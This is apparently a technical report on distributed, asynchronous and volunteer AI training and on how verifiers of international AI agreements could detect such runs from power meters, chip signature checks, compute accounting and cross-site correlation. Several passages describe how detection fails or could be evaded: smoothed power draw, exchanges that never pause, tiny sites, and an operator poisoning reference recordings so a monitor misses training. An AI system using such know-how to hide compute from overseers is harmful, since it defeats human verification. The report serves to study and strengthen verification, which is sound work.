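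Meta's Prometheus is a single site in Ohio with GPUs spread over many buildings. Lee and colleagues describe hundreds of thousands of GPUs that function as one machine, and report that Meta trained its Muse models there. They also report that the training runs for Muse Wonder had one interruption for every 47,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop about every 28 minutes. Meta has since improved the figure to 54,000, but a job on a million GPUs would still stop about every three minutes.

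### Large sites that exchange rarely

Frequent failures are one reason to loosen the connection between sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports simulations with high failure rates in which synchronous training spent only 27% of its time on useful work. Google's variant of DiLoCo spent 88%, because a failure in one group of chips did not stop the others. In a simulation with eight data centers, the variant also cut the required bandwidth from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second.

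Google has also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. Sending one set of 16-bit gradients for this model would take 38 seconds at 5 Gbps and 96 seconds at 2 Gbps, so exchanging them at every step would have left the chips idle most of the time. Douillard reports that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization.

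In November 2026, the company Core Automation trained a model at two sites about 9,000 miles apart, with different GPUs at each site and a 25 Gbps link between them. The model had about 32 billion parameters in a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token. Bandwidth limits training over such a link much more than distance does. A signal travels 9,000 miles of fiber in about 0.07 seconds, but a full set of 16-bit gradients would take about 20 seconds to send. With an exchange every 100 steps, the sending time would average 0.2 seconds per step.

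The table shows how long different links would take to send 16-bit gradients for a trillion-parameter model, ignoring the signal's travel time. The Microsoft figure is the maximum capacity of its long-distance AI network, according to a company executive quoted by Lockwood.

| Link | Capacity | Time to send the gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, between two regions | 16 to 48 Pbps | 0.3 to 1 ms |
| Epoch AI's 10 GW design | 6 Pbps | 3 ms |
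| Microsoft's long-distance network | up to 0.4 Pbps | 40 ms |
| Core Automation's run | 25 Gbps | 11 minutes |
| Google's four-region run | 2 to 5 Gbps | 53 minutes to 2.2 hours |

A link of a few gigabits per second is too slow for exchanging gradients at every step when training a model this large, unless the developer compresses them enormously. With a petabit-per-second link, the developer can exchange them at every step or less often.

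### What a meter at each site would record

Splitting a run reduces the swing at each site in megawatts, but not necessarily as a share of the site's load. Suppose a company divides the earlier 100 MW run equally among four sites that exchange gradients at every step. Each site then draws 25 MW while its chips compute and 17.5 MW during the exchange. The swing falls from 30 MW to 7.5 MW, which is still 30% of the site's peak. The spectral line at 1 Hz falls in the same proportion, from 15.5 MW to 3.9 MW.

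The line tracker should therefore detect the run about as easily at each of the four sites as at the original one, unless the company uses a bigger site and fills the rest of it with other work. That other work would also hide a small, unsplit run.

Distance can make the relative swing slightly stronger. If the long-distance exchange adds 0.1 seconds to each one-second step, the chips spend 64% of their time computing instead of 70%, and the cadence falls to 0.91 Hz. The formula for a two-level wave then gives a line of 4.3 MW at each site instead of 3.9 MW. Overlapping the exchange with computing would avoid most of this increase.

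The relative power swing also persists if the four sites synchronize rarely, because each site then acts as one large worker whose power still rises and falls fully with each inner training step.

Exchanges may be less frequent for a very large model. In Epoch AI's design, they occur at about 0.2 Hz, which is below the tracker's search band of 0.3 to 1.7 Hz. The average site draws 435 MW. If its power fell by 30% during each 220-millisecond exchange, the trace would show a 130 MW drop every five seconds. Because the drop is so short, the first five spectral lines would each have about the same amplitude, 10 or 11 MW.

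Several of these lines would lie inside the search band, but the tracker might still miss them because they would occupy about every third frequency bin and raise the median against which it compares each line. Exchanges inside each site, which Epoch AI did not model, would also change the pattern.

### How closely the sites keep time

In a synchronous run, the sites wait for each other at every step, so timing errors between them cannot build up as they do in DiLoCo. The remaining offset is roughly the time a signal takes to travel between sites. For Wisconsin and Atlanta, this is about 6 milliseconds, or 0.6% of a one-second cycle. Even with an offset of 24 milliseconds, the time for a full trip around the ring in Epoch AI's design, two equal power swings at 1 Hz would combine to 99.7% of their full strength.

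The dips in power may begin at different times across sites, because a site that finishes its share of the batch early has to wait for the others. If one site slows down by 10%, every other site also takes 10% longer per step and spends the extra time idle. An overheating rack in Atlanta could lengthen the power cycle in Wisconsin, and a failure that stops the run would reduce power use at both. An observer could use these shared changes to link two sites even if their operator had not disclosed that they were working together.

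Power swings are much less synchronized across sites that rarely exchange updates. Each site runs its training steps at its own pace, and a fault disrupts only that site's rhythm until the next exchange. With one-second steps, even a 1% difference in speed puts two sites half a cycle apart after 50 steps. If the sites wait for each other at the outer steps, they still share the infrequent power dips that occur there. In Google's newest variant, a site can continue without the others, so these dips need not coincide either.

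### Several data centers on one grid

Sites that pulse together can set off oscillations over a wide area if they are on the same electric grid. Wisconsin and Atlanta are both on the grid that serves the eastern United States, as are the 23 locations in Epoch AI's design. Core Automation's sites are more than a third of the way around the world from each other, so they are almost certainly on separate grids.

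No grid study appears to have modeled one run split among several sites. In the closest study, Ko and Zhu simulated data centers that each ran their own training jobs. They placed seven 1 GW data centers on a simplified model of the western North American grid with a total load of 60.8 GW. Only 20% of each data center's demand came from AI jobs with fluctuating power. With a 30% drop in power during exchanges, the main job at each site would swing by roughly 54 MW.

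The combined swing was less than 1% of the grid's load, yet the frequency at some generators varied by up to about 0.2 Hz from highest to lowest. A grid has natural frequencies at which its generators tend to swing against each other, and the modeled grid had one at 1.06 Hz, close to the rate at which the training jobs' power use rose and fell. Even data centers with a small share of the load can cause a large response if their power use swings at such a frequency.

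Ko and Zhu also replaced the seven data centers with three larger ones that had the same total demand. The oscillations became much stronger, probably in part because three independent beats cancel less than seven do. By the square-root rule, seven swings of 54 MW with unrelated timing typically add up to about 143 MW, and three swings of 126 MW to about 218 MW. If a synchronous run were split over seven sites, its beats would not cancel at all, and the total swing would be 378 MW, as large as if the whole run were in one place.

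The location of the sites also matters. When Ko and Zhu spread the seven data centers over the grid instead of grouping them, the oscillations near 1.2 Hz grew stronger and others appeared near 0.5 and 0.8 Hz. The scattered sites were close to more of the places where the grid is sensitive. But in one simulation with the sites grouped, the nearby voltage fell so low that the program could not continue.

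The effect of one shared cadence is harder to predict. With grouped sites, Ko and Zhu found stronger oscillations when all the cadences were between 0.95 and 1.05 Hz than when they ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 Hz. With scattered sites, the narrow range was less harmful because it excluded a natural frequency at 0.85 Hz. A synchronous run concentrates all its power swings at one cadence and its multiples, so the response would depend heavily on whether one of these matched a natural frequency.

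Sites that pulse together could also weaken an oscillation. If generators in two regions swing in opposite directions, simultaneous drops in demand in both regions have opposing effects on the oscillation. The oscillation would be strongest if the sites were in the same region, or in opposite regions with opposite timing. Two DiLoCo sites could drift into opposite timing for a while, but sites in a synchronous run would not.

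A slow cadence is not necessarily safer for the grid. Ko and Zhu repeated their tests on a model of part of the eastern grid, whose troublesome natural frequencies were mostly below 0.5 Hz. Training jobs with cadences near 1 Hz caused oscillations only half as large as in the western model. But several of the eastern model's troublesome frequencies were below 0.25 Hz, and Epoch AI's 10 GW run would have a cadence of about 0.2 Hz. If power dropped by 30% at every site, the run's combined power draw would have a component of about 250 MW at that frequency.

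Both models probably overestimate the danger. Ko and Zhu started with grids that were already unstable at some frequencies, and a real grid with better damping would respond less. They also assumed that the data centers did not smooth their power draw.

Reducing the fluctuations at the data centers by 50 to 90% shrank the oscillations far more than adding damping at the generators did. Microsoft has developed three ways to reduce these fluctuations for large jobs: software can give idle chips extra work, GPUs can enforce limits on their own power, and on-site energy storage can absorb the remaining fluctuations. These measures could also weaken the beat that a meter records at each site, depending on where the storage connects.

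## Asynchronous, mixed-hardware and volunteer training

Workers wait for each other less often in ordinary DiLoCo than in synchronous training, but a slow or broken worker still delays all the others at the next outer step. In asynchronous training, each worker continues without waiting for the others. This lets a developer combine old and new chips, or borrow machines that may become unavailable at any moment, without slowing the whole run.

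### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

Google's version, Decoupled DiLoCo, has several workers and a central synchronizer, a program that holds the shared copy of the model. The synchronizer runs on ordinary processors, which are more reliable than AI chips. Google divides the model into 24 parts and updates one at every step, so each part is updated every 24 steps. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes how each update works.

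1. The workers report. After every inner step, each worker sends the synchronizer a short message. It gives the number of steps the worker has taken and, for each part of the model, the steps and tokens it has processed since that part's last update. The worker goes straight on to its next step.

2. The synchronizer waits until at least K workers have reported. In most of the experiments K was 1, so a single healthy worker was enough to keep the run going.

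3. If there is time, it waits a little longer for slower workers. An exchange can take up to two inner steps without delaying anyone, which leaves

spare time = 2 × (length of a step) − (wait for K reports) − (length of the exchange)

With one-second steps, a first report after 0.3 seconds and an exchange of 0.5 seconds, the spare time is 1.2 seconds. The synchronizer uses some of it as a grace window and keeps the rest as a safety margin.

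4. It fetches the part from every worker that reported in time, works out how each worker has changed it, and gives each change a weight:

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

Suppose one worker has processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps, while another has lost half its chips and processed 12 million in the same number of steps. Each worker's weight is its tokens multiplied by its tokens per step. With tokens counted in millions, the weights are 24 × 1 = 24 and 12 × 0.5 = 6, so the second worker gets a quarter of the weight for processing half as many tokens.

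5. It merges the changes, averaging their lengths and their directions separately. A plain average would shrink as the number of workers grows, because their changes are almost unrelated, but Google's method keeps it at full length. With 16 workers, using this method for most of the model raised the average score on a set of vision tests from 28.2 to 33.6.

6. It applies the outer step and sends the new version of the part to all the workers, which overwrite their own copies and keep training.

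A worker that misses the grace window receives the new version too. It loses its own recent changes to that part, but it can still contribute to the next part one step later.

### Failures

When a chip fails, its worker drops the surrounding block of chips and continues with a smaller batch. The failure doesn't interrupt the other workers. After a short stall, a worker resumes with slightly outdated parameters, which the normal updates correct within 24 steps.

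A worker that joins for the first time or returns after a long failure copies all the model's parameters and AdamW averages from a healthy worker. During the transfer, the healthy worker keeps training, and the receiving worker stores the updates that the synchronizer sends out. When the transfer finishes, the receiving worker applies those updates all at once and starts training.

Google tested this with simulated failures. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds:

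(365 × 24 × 3,600 s) / 1,200,000 = 26 s

The table shows the results for a cluster of that size. The second column is the computing capacity that did useful work, and the third is the time during which at least part of the run was training.

| Arrangement | Useful work | Time with some training |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, needs every chip | 27% | 27% |
| Synchronous, can continue on fewer chips | 58% | 59% |
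| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 workers | 70% | 90% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 workers | 88% | 100% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 workers | 93% | 100% |

Douillard compares the 88% with the 27% in the first row. The 58% in the second row is a fairer baseline, because Google's Gemini runs can already continue on fewer chips.

Losing workers at random did little harm to the model. A 5-billion-parameter model trained with eight workers and the same simulated failures averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.6 on vision tests, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for the model trained synchronously in a run that could continue on fewer chips.

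### Mixed chips and borrowed machines

Google also trained a small model on eight workers, four using one generation of its TPU chips and four using another. The slowest workers were 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added 10% of artificial variation. When the synchronizer waited for all eight workers, the chips were busy only 84% of the time. When it waited only for the first, they were busy all the time, but the average vision score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Most merges happened after only one worker had reported, so the synchronizer probably discarded much of the others' work. With the grace window, the chips stayed fully busy and the vision score recovered to 37.0.

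The same design lets a developer add workers for a few hours and then release them. In one experiment, a run with four permanent workers periodically expanded to 16, imitating chips that become free at night. It finished in 62% of the original time with the same total computing. A synchronous run with the same extra chips needed 80%, and small additions slowed it down because every new worker had to receive the current model before training could continue.

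Google used eight workers for the 12-billion-parameter run across the United States: three in the West, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. Each step took about as long as it did with eight workers in a single data center.

All of these workers belonged to one company with good hardware. Each could hold the entire model, which few volunteers' machines can do.

### Pipelines of small machines

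Pipeline training avoids this requirement by dividing the model's layers into stages. A machine on the first stage runs the first few layers and passes its results to a machine on the second, and so on. In the backward pass, gradients travel the other way. Normally each machine has a fixed place in the pipeline, so one failure stops the whole pipeline.

*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) replaces the fixed pipeline with a group of interchangeable machines at each stage. Small programs route each piece of work through the stages separately, choosing at each stage the machine that has spent the least total time on earlier requests. A machine that is twice as fast therefore receives twice as much work. If a machine doesn't respond, the program sends the work to another machine at the same stage and ignores the unresponsive one until it announces itself again.

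Departures can leave one stage short of machines, so every five minutes the system moves a machine from the least busy stage to the busiest, where it downloads that stage's layers from its new neighbors. In a simulation based on 32 hours of real arrivals and departures, training speed in the last hour was 89% of the best possible with this rebalancing, compared with 45% without it.

Once a stage has accumulated enough gradients, the machines on it average them with an all-reduce and update their layers. Only machines that hold the same layers take part.

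Sending results between machines over the internet at every stage becomes more practical as models grow, because calculation grows faster than traffic. If a layer is an n × n matrix and so is its input, the multiplication takes about n³ operations and produces n² numbers to send. Doubling n therefore multiplies the calculation by eight but the traffic by only four. Ryabinin and colleagues tested this on links of 500 megabits per second (Mbps). With the layers of a small 2018 language model, the GPUs were busy 18% of the time. With layers the size of GPT-3's, they were busy 82% of the time, or 60% when messages had a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, which is roughly the delay between continents.

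The largest test used 400 T4s, low-power GPUs that the researchers rented cheaply because the cloud company could take them back at any time. They spent about four weeks training a one-billion-parameter model that reused its parameters so often that it needed as much computing as an ordinary 13-billion-parameter model. It learned about as well per step as the same model trained conventionally on 128 A100s.

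In a separate speed test, the T4s processed 17.6 samples per second, 92% of their speed with a perfect network. A group of 56 A100s processed 16.9, or 66% of its perfect-network speed, because faster chips spend more of their time waiting for data. Together the two groups reached 27.3, about a fifth less than the sum of their individual speeds.

The company Pluralis has since compressed the data passed between stages up to 100-fold. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Pluralis has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way and a slightly smaller one on a network of volunteers.

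### The largest runs over the internet

The biggest training runs over the internet, however, have relied on servers with eight data-center GPUs each. The table compares three of these runs. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25%.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
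| Participants | Up to 14 servers at once, 30 contributors | Approved members | 17 at once on average, at least 70 in total |
| Hardware | 8 H100s per server | – | At least 8 B200s per participant |
| Link speed | 500 to 4,000 Mbps | – | 500 Mbps down, 110 Mbps up |
| Time spent computing | 83% worldwide, 96% within the US | – | 94.5% |
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 |

INTELLECT-1 finished in November 2024 after 42 days. Its organizer, the company Prime Intellect, admitted only contributors it had approved. The run used DiLoCo with H = 100, and a background program measured the links between servers so that the ring for each all-reduce avoided the slowest ones.

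In Jaghouar and colleagues' training run, each server sent a signal every two seconds, and the others continued without it if they received nothing for six seconds. This worked well when servers left one at a time. When four of the twelve disappeared at once, training became less stable and the researchers went back to a saved checkpoint.

Consilience was the first large run on Psyche, a network built by the company Nous Research. It used DeMo, which sends small messages at every step. Compressing and unpacking these messages takes less than 1% of training time, according to Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*. The model did no better than guessing on MMLU. According to Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche*, the project has shifted from proving that large runs are possible to training several useful models in parallel.

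Covenant-72B was the largest of these runs as of March 2026, and anyone with suitable hardware could join. It used SparseLoCo with H = 30. From every 4,096 values, each participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position, which gives the 146-fold compression that *Covenant-72B* reports:

(4,096 / 64) × (32 bits / 14 bits) = 146

By the same arithmetic, each message was about 2 GB. Uploading it at 110 Mbps would take 143 seconds, but the entire exchange reportedly took 70 seconds. The speed limits may apply to each GPU instead of each participant, which would bring the figures much closer together.

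Since strangers could join, the organizers had to check their work. A program called Gauntlet applied participants' updates to the model one at a time and measured whether the loss on a small sample of text went down. It also compared the improvement on text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. An update copied from someone else would improve the model no more on the assigned text than on other text, and the participant would receive a negative score. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates, and Gauntlet used updates from 16.9 of them.

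The result was about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data center on almost twice as many tokens and released in 2023. Llama 2 70B scores 65.6 on MMLU. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes an April 2026 plan to train a trillion-parameter model on the same network. If all its parameters were active for every token and it were trained on as much text as Covenant-72B, it would take 14 times as much computing.

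### How far behind the largest centralized runs

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs had used about 1,000 times less computing than the largest centralized ones, such as the run for xAI's Grok 4. But they were growing much faster, by about 20 times a year since 2020, compared with 5 times a year for the largest models overall. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years. (Epoch AI says five and a half.)

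Covenant-72B did not narrow this gap. A common rule puts the number of calculations in a training run at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

INTELLECT-1: 6 × (10 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10¹²) = 6 × 10²²

Covenant-72B: 6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) = 4.8 × 10²³

The second figure is within the range Epoch AI had given for earlier runs, 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ calculations. To keep up with the trend, the largest internet run at the end of 2026 would need about 10²⁵, more than 20 times as many as Covenant-72B required.

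The gap in speed may also be wider than Epoch AI estimated. It put the network that trained Covenant-72B at 9 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second, about 300 times slower than a leading data center, but the run's own figures imply a much lower speed. An average of 17 participants each processed 30 batches of 393,216 tokens in every 1,270-second round, or 158,000 tokens per second together. At six calculations per parameter per token, that is 7 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, more than 4,000 times slower than the data center. It is unclear why the two figures differ.

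Epoch AI believes the methods could work at the scale of the leading models, and that gathering enough chips is the harder problem. It cites Folding@home, a network of computers lent by volunteers for protein research, which peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second. A hundred days at that speed would be enough to train a model like GPT-4, from 2023. It also cites Bitcoin's network, which is worth about $30 billion, roughly the price of a one-gigawatt data center. These examples suggest room for networks 30 to 3,000 times larger than today's training networks, which could sustain the current growth for three to six years. Epoch AI still doubts that training runs over the internet will catch up with the leading models this decade.

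Model quality would suffer as well. Epoch AI reads Charles and colleagues as showing that going from one DiLoCo worker to eight lowers quality as much as losing a third of the computing. If that trend continued to 10,000 workers, a run would need six times as much computing as a centralized one to produce an equally good model. This is a very rough guess, because nobody has tested DiLoCo with nearly that many workers.

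### The common pause

The Google, INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B teams measured when chips were computing and when they were waiting, but did not record power draw. The power claims below are inferred from those timings and from measurements of synchronous training.

Decoupled DiLoCo should remove the outer dip. Google's recordings of chip operations during the run across the United States showed that each exchange fitted within a single training step and that the chips kept computing throughout. In the test with mixed chips, similar recordings showed idle gaps when the synchronizer waited for all eight workers, but none when it waited for one. The dip therefore depends on a software setting as well as on the network. The inner beat should remain, for the same reason as in ordinary DiLoCo.

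The servers in the big internet runs did pause together. INTELLECT-1's servers all stopped for each exchange and whenever a new server joined. Letting the new server download the model while the others trained caused small jumps in the loss, so the team paused the entire run instead. These pauses lasted 30 to 60 minutes and happened every few days. During them, the power of up to 13 servers on three continents would have dropped at the same time and stayed low.

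Covenant-72B's pauses were probably more regular because its participants computed for a fixed 20 minutes in each round, regardless of hardware speed. Different chips would have completed different numbers of steps in that time, but power should still have dipped about every 21 minutes at every site. Meters at two sites could therefore have recorded matching dips even if the timing of their training steps did not match.

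Consilience is harder to assess. DeMo exchanges data at every step, which would keep all the sites synchronized if they waited for each exchange to finish. If they kept computing in the meantime, they would be less closely synchronized.

### Failures and changing membership

If the 100 MW site ran one synchronous job, a failure would cut its power by 77 MW, as much as an outer dip. If the same chips formed eight independent workers, the site would have just as many failures, but each would stop only one worker and cut power by a little under 10 MW.

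In Google's simulation, some part of a run with eight workers was almost always training, so the run's total power would fluctuate but rarely fall to idle.

Participants joining and leaving change a run's total power consumption more slowly. INTELLECT-1 grew from four servers to 14, so its power consumption must have more than tripled over six weeks. No single meter would have recorded the whole increase, because the servers were in up to eight data centers. At any one site, a participant joining or leaving looks like any other job starting or stopping.

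An observer can also misjudge the size of a run by counting active sites. In Covenant-72B, about 44% more participants submitted updates than Gauntlet accepted. The rejected participants may have used as much electricity as the others without affecting the model, or almost none if they had copied their updates.

Google's system can log every step, failure and merge in enough detail to repeat a run exactly. Comparing such a log with power readings from each worker would show directly how much of this account is right.

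### Different chips, different beats

Mixed hardware should split the inner beat into several lines. Suppose the 100 MW site has eight equal workers, four taking one step per second and four running 18% slower. The lines would be at 1 Hz and 0.82 Hz, about three frequency bins apart on the tracker that Kimpson and colleagues built. If the workers' timing is unrelated, each group of four would typically produce a 3.9 MW line, whereas eight workers running at the same speed would typically produce a single 5.5 MW line. A synchronous run would produce a single 15.5 MW line.

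This alone would probably not defeat the tracker. Each of the two lines has half the power of the single one, which lowers its contrast by ln 2, or about 0.7. A steady line would then score 2.3 instead of 3.0, still above the threshold of about 0.9. The lines were calculated rather than measured, unlike the 18% difference.

In a SWARM-type pipeline, a machine works when a request arrives and otherwise waits, and requests come from many sources at irregular times. Its power draw may therefore resemble that of a GPU serving users more than that of a GPU in a synchronous training run.

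The optimizer update, the clearest sign of training visible on a single chip, could also become very rare. In one test by Ryabinin and colleagues, 16 GPUs took 168 minutes to process a batch with GPT-3-sized layers and another 7 minutes to average the gradients. At that rate, they would update their parameters only about once every three hours. A bigger group would process batches faster, but a probe that records for five seconds would still miss most updates.

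In some volunteer projects, most of the machines run inference instead of training. INTELLECT-2, another Prime Intellect project, used more than 800 machines to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. The machines that generated attempted solutions to problems used four times as much computing as those that trained on them. Generating solutions is inference, so most participants' power draw should have looked like that of ordinary model serving.

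### Why a small site is hard to classify

The small size of the sites is probably the biggest difficulty for an observer. Eight H100s draw at most 5.6 kW, and a complete server needs about 10 kW, roughly as much as a home electric-car charger. INTELLECT-1's 14 servers together needed about 140 kW, or 0.14% of the power of the 100 MW site. A run that drew a gigawatt would need about 100,000 such servers.

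One of these servers might be in a building that draws 10 MW. If meter noise is 0.5% of the average reading, as Kimpson and colleagues assume, each reading is off by about 50 kW, five times the server's consumption. Averaging over a long recording can reveal a regular signal weaker than the noise, but it can't remove the power drawn by the building's other equipment.

A meter on the server's own circuit would be much more likely to record the exchanges and the slow training steps. But air conditioners and pumps also draw a few kilowatts and switch on and off every few minutes, and a server running batches of scientific calculations could have a similar rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues did not test their tracker on loads this small and slow, so how often it would confuse training with other loads on a 10 kW circuit is unknown.

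## What a verifier can still observe

The training rhythm is hardest to find when a meter covers many small workers that keep computing during their exchanges. A verifier who expects such a run needs other evidence, some from individual chips and network cables and some from the business records of cloud companies and chip makers.

### Checking a chip against its declared work

A classifier learns to recognize training from examples, so it can fail on work missing from those examples. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) proposed recording the power draw of permitted work instead. An inspector reads the code running on some chips, confirms that it is allowed and records the chips' power draw at the same time. Later, the inspector only has to check that the power draw still resembles the recording. This method does not depend on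 chips pausing together. Kimpson calls it a signature check and published a test of it in November 2026.

Kimpson collected 23.4 hours of current recordings from one H200, using the same kind of coil as Gargiulo and Kulp. All the AI work used a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was generating text, processing prompts and idling. Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and computed 25 features of each, none of which depends on the absolute size of the current.

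The detector is an isolation forest, which measures how unusual a window is. Its 500 decision trees split the data at random, and an unusual window takes fewer splits to separate from the rest. Kimpson built the forest from declared work only, so it had no examples of training. Kimpson then set the threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceeded in a separate set of declared recordings. When the detector runs continuously, it starts a new window every second and raises an alarm if three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

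On the test day, the monitor detected all 188 usable periods of training hidden inside declared work. These periods lasted from five seconds to four minutes, and the median detection delay was 3.0 seconds. In 47 cases, an alarm was already on when the training began. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but most of that time was idle and less than half an hour was text generation. With so little data, the rate on a busy chip could be as high as six false alarms an hour. The check also flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in Kimpson's other tests of disguised training.

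Kimpson counted a window as training only if it contained a complete step, so the result may not carry over to internet training runs, whose steps last much longer than five seconds. The forward and backward passes may still differ enough from declared work to raise an alarm, but nobody has tested this.

An alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. The check therefore suits an agreement that requires operators to declare everything they run. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation.

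### Why the reference recordings matter

The signature check depends on the quality of its recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. Such false alarms are a nuisance, but the verifier would at least notice the problem.

A different mistake was much harder to notice. Kimpson included idling in the recordings that set the threshold, but not in those used to build the forest. Idle windows then looked very unusual, which pushed the threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 periods of training. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so it appeared to work perfectly. An operator who trained during the reference recordings could make the monitor miss training in the same way, with no visible sign of failure.

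Kimpson therefore recommends that verifiers witness the recordings and regularly test the monitor on work they know to be training. In such a test, the working monitor flagged all of the openly run training, and the faulty one flagged 0.17%. The test work should resemble the declared work as closely as possible, because a damaged monitor may still catch obvious training. The recordings should also span several days, because a monitor using references from a single session flagged 29% of the text generation on other days, although the work was the same.

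The experiment covered one chip and one model. A company that serves dozens of models would need recordings of all of them, and Kimpson did not test how well the check works with that many. At one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 GPUs would also produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier could instead monitor a random sample. If 1% of the GPUs were doing undeclared work, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but would still produce about 800 false alarms a day. A usable system would need a stricter alarm rule or an automatic way to resolve most alarms.

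### Checking that the declared work adds up

A verifier can also check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests re-running samples of the declared work on physically secured chips to confirm that the operator described it correctly. The verifier then adds up the computing that all the declared work should have taken and compares the total with an estimate from power meters. Scher and Thiergart call the general approach compute accounting. The operator has to show that too little chip time is left unexplained for a forbidden training run, whether synchronous or not.

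The estimate from power meters is the weak point. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings from an A100 could not rule out a hidden workload as large as the chip's entire declared capacity. Under the study's most favorable conditions, the largest hidden workload that the readings could not rule out fell to 6% of that capacity. Those conditions include re-running the declared work and knowing the chip's clock speed, which no deployed method can yet observe from outside.

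Even 6% is a lot of computing at a large site. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, so 6% of the capacity of 100,000 H100s over 100 days is

0.06 × 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶ s ≈ 5 × 10²⁵

That is about 100 times as many calculations as Covenant-72B needed. The estimate assumes that a result for one chip holds for a whole site, which Kimpson and colleagues do not claim.

### Comparing meters at several sites

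Sites that share a training run may pause at the same moments, so a verifier can look for matching patterns in their power use. Grid engineers have begun to study such patterns because data centers endanger the grid more when their power swings coincide. *Real-Time Edge-based Detection of Correlated AI Data-Center Load Episodes* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) simulated three facilities of 200 to 250 MW on a model of the New England grid. It measured the correlation between each pair of power traces, which is 1 if two traces rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.04 when the facilities ran independently and 0.43 when they often changed phase together.

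A small neural network used the three correlations to decide which situation it was in. With one minute of data it was right 77% of the time, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer. Longer recordings help, and Chaudhary and colleagues give a formula for how much. The chance that the detector gives a random window from the synchronized sites a higher score than one from the independent sites is

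Φ(0.14 × √T)

where T is the length of the window in seconds and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula gives 86% for one minute, close to the measured 84%, and 99% for five minutes, which they did not test.

The study provides little evidence about DiLoCo-style runs. The simulated facilities stayed synchronized by copying each other's phases, and their power changed only twice a second, too slowly to capture the full range of fast power fluctuations during training. A synchronous run across several sites should produce a strong correlation in their power use, but DiLoCo sites' power patterns have little in common between exchanges, so most five-minute windows would contain no shared pattern to detect.

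A better method for DiLoCo would be to compare when power dips at different sites over many hours. Suppose two sites each pause about every 520 seconds, as in the earlier example, and their pauses begin within two seconds of each other. Unrelated sites would match this closely 4/520, or 0.8%, of the time. If the pauses come at irregular intervals, each further match is new evidence, and the chance of three in a row is about one in two million. That is still too high for a large search. A thousand sites form about 500,000 pairs, so the verifier would have roughly a one-in-four chance of finding a false match. Requiring a fourth match reduces this to about 0.2%.

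Perfectly regular pauses are weaker evidence that two sites are working on the same job, because unrelated jobs with the same schedule would stay aligned if they happened to line up once. Simultaneous faults and unplanned stops are more useful because matching schedules are unlikely to explain them. A voltage disturbance can also make power draw drop at several sites on the same grid at once, so a verifier would have to exclude those moments. None of this helps if the sites keep computing through every exchange, as they do in Decoupled DiLoCo.

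### Power smoothing for the grid

Data centers smooth their power draw to protect the grid, using batteries or limits in the chips and software, so a smooth trace does not indicate bad faith. But smoothing also removes information that a verifier could use.

A verifier may still be able to detect the training line after smoothing. If equipment removes 90% of the swing at the 100 MW site, the line at 1 Hz falls from 15.5 MW to about 1.6 MW. Meter noise of 0.5% would add an error of about 0.5 MW to each reading, but averaging five minutes of readings would remove most of it. The line tracker from Kimpson and colleagues might still work, because smoothing would also reduce noise in the rest of the search band. However, smoothing concentrated on the training frequency would weaken the line more than the rest of the band.

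Storage built to smooth the one-second cycle would have little effect on DiLoCo's long pauses. Flattening that cycle takes 21 MW for 0.3 seconds, or 6.3 megajoules. Filling a 77 MW dip that lasts 20 seconds would take 1,540 megajoules, over 200 times as much. Smoothing in the chips or their software does not have this limit, because it keeps the power draw from falling.

A verifier can keep batteries from masking changes in the chips' power draw by placing the meter between the batteries and the chips. This requires access to the site, as most of the remaining methods do. If the chips themselves hold their power steady, the verifier needs evidence other than the shape of the power trace.

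### Data that leaves the site

Network traffic is a good candidate for a verifier to observe in a run across several sites, because the workers can't merge their models without exchanging data over outside cables. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect little from network traffic as a signal. They reason that the exchanges between chips stay on a site's internal network, leaving only modest outside traffic such as dataset downloads. Their reasoning holds only for a run at a single site.

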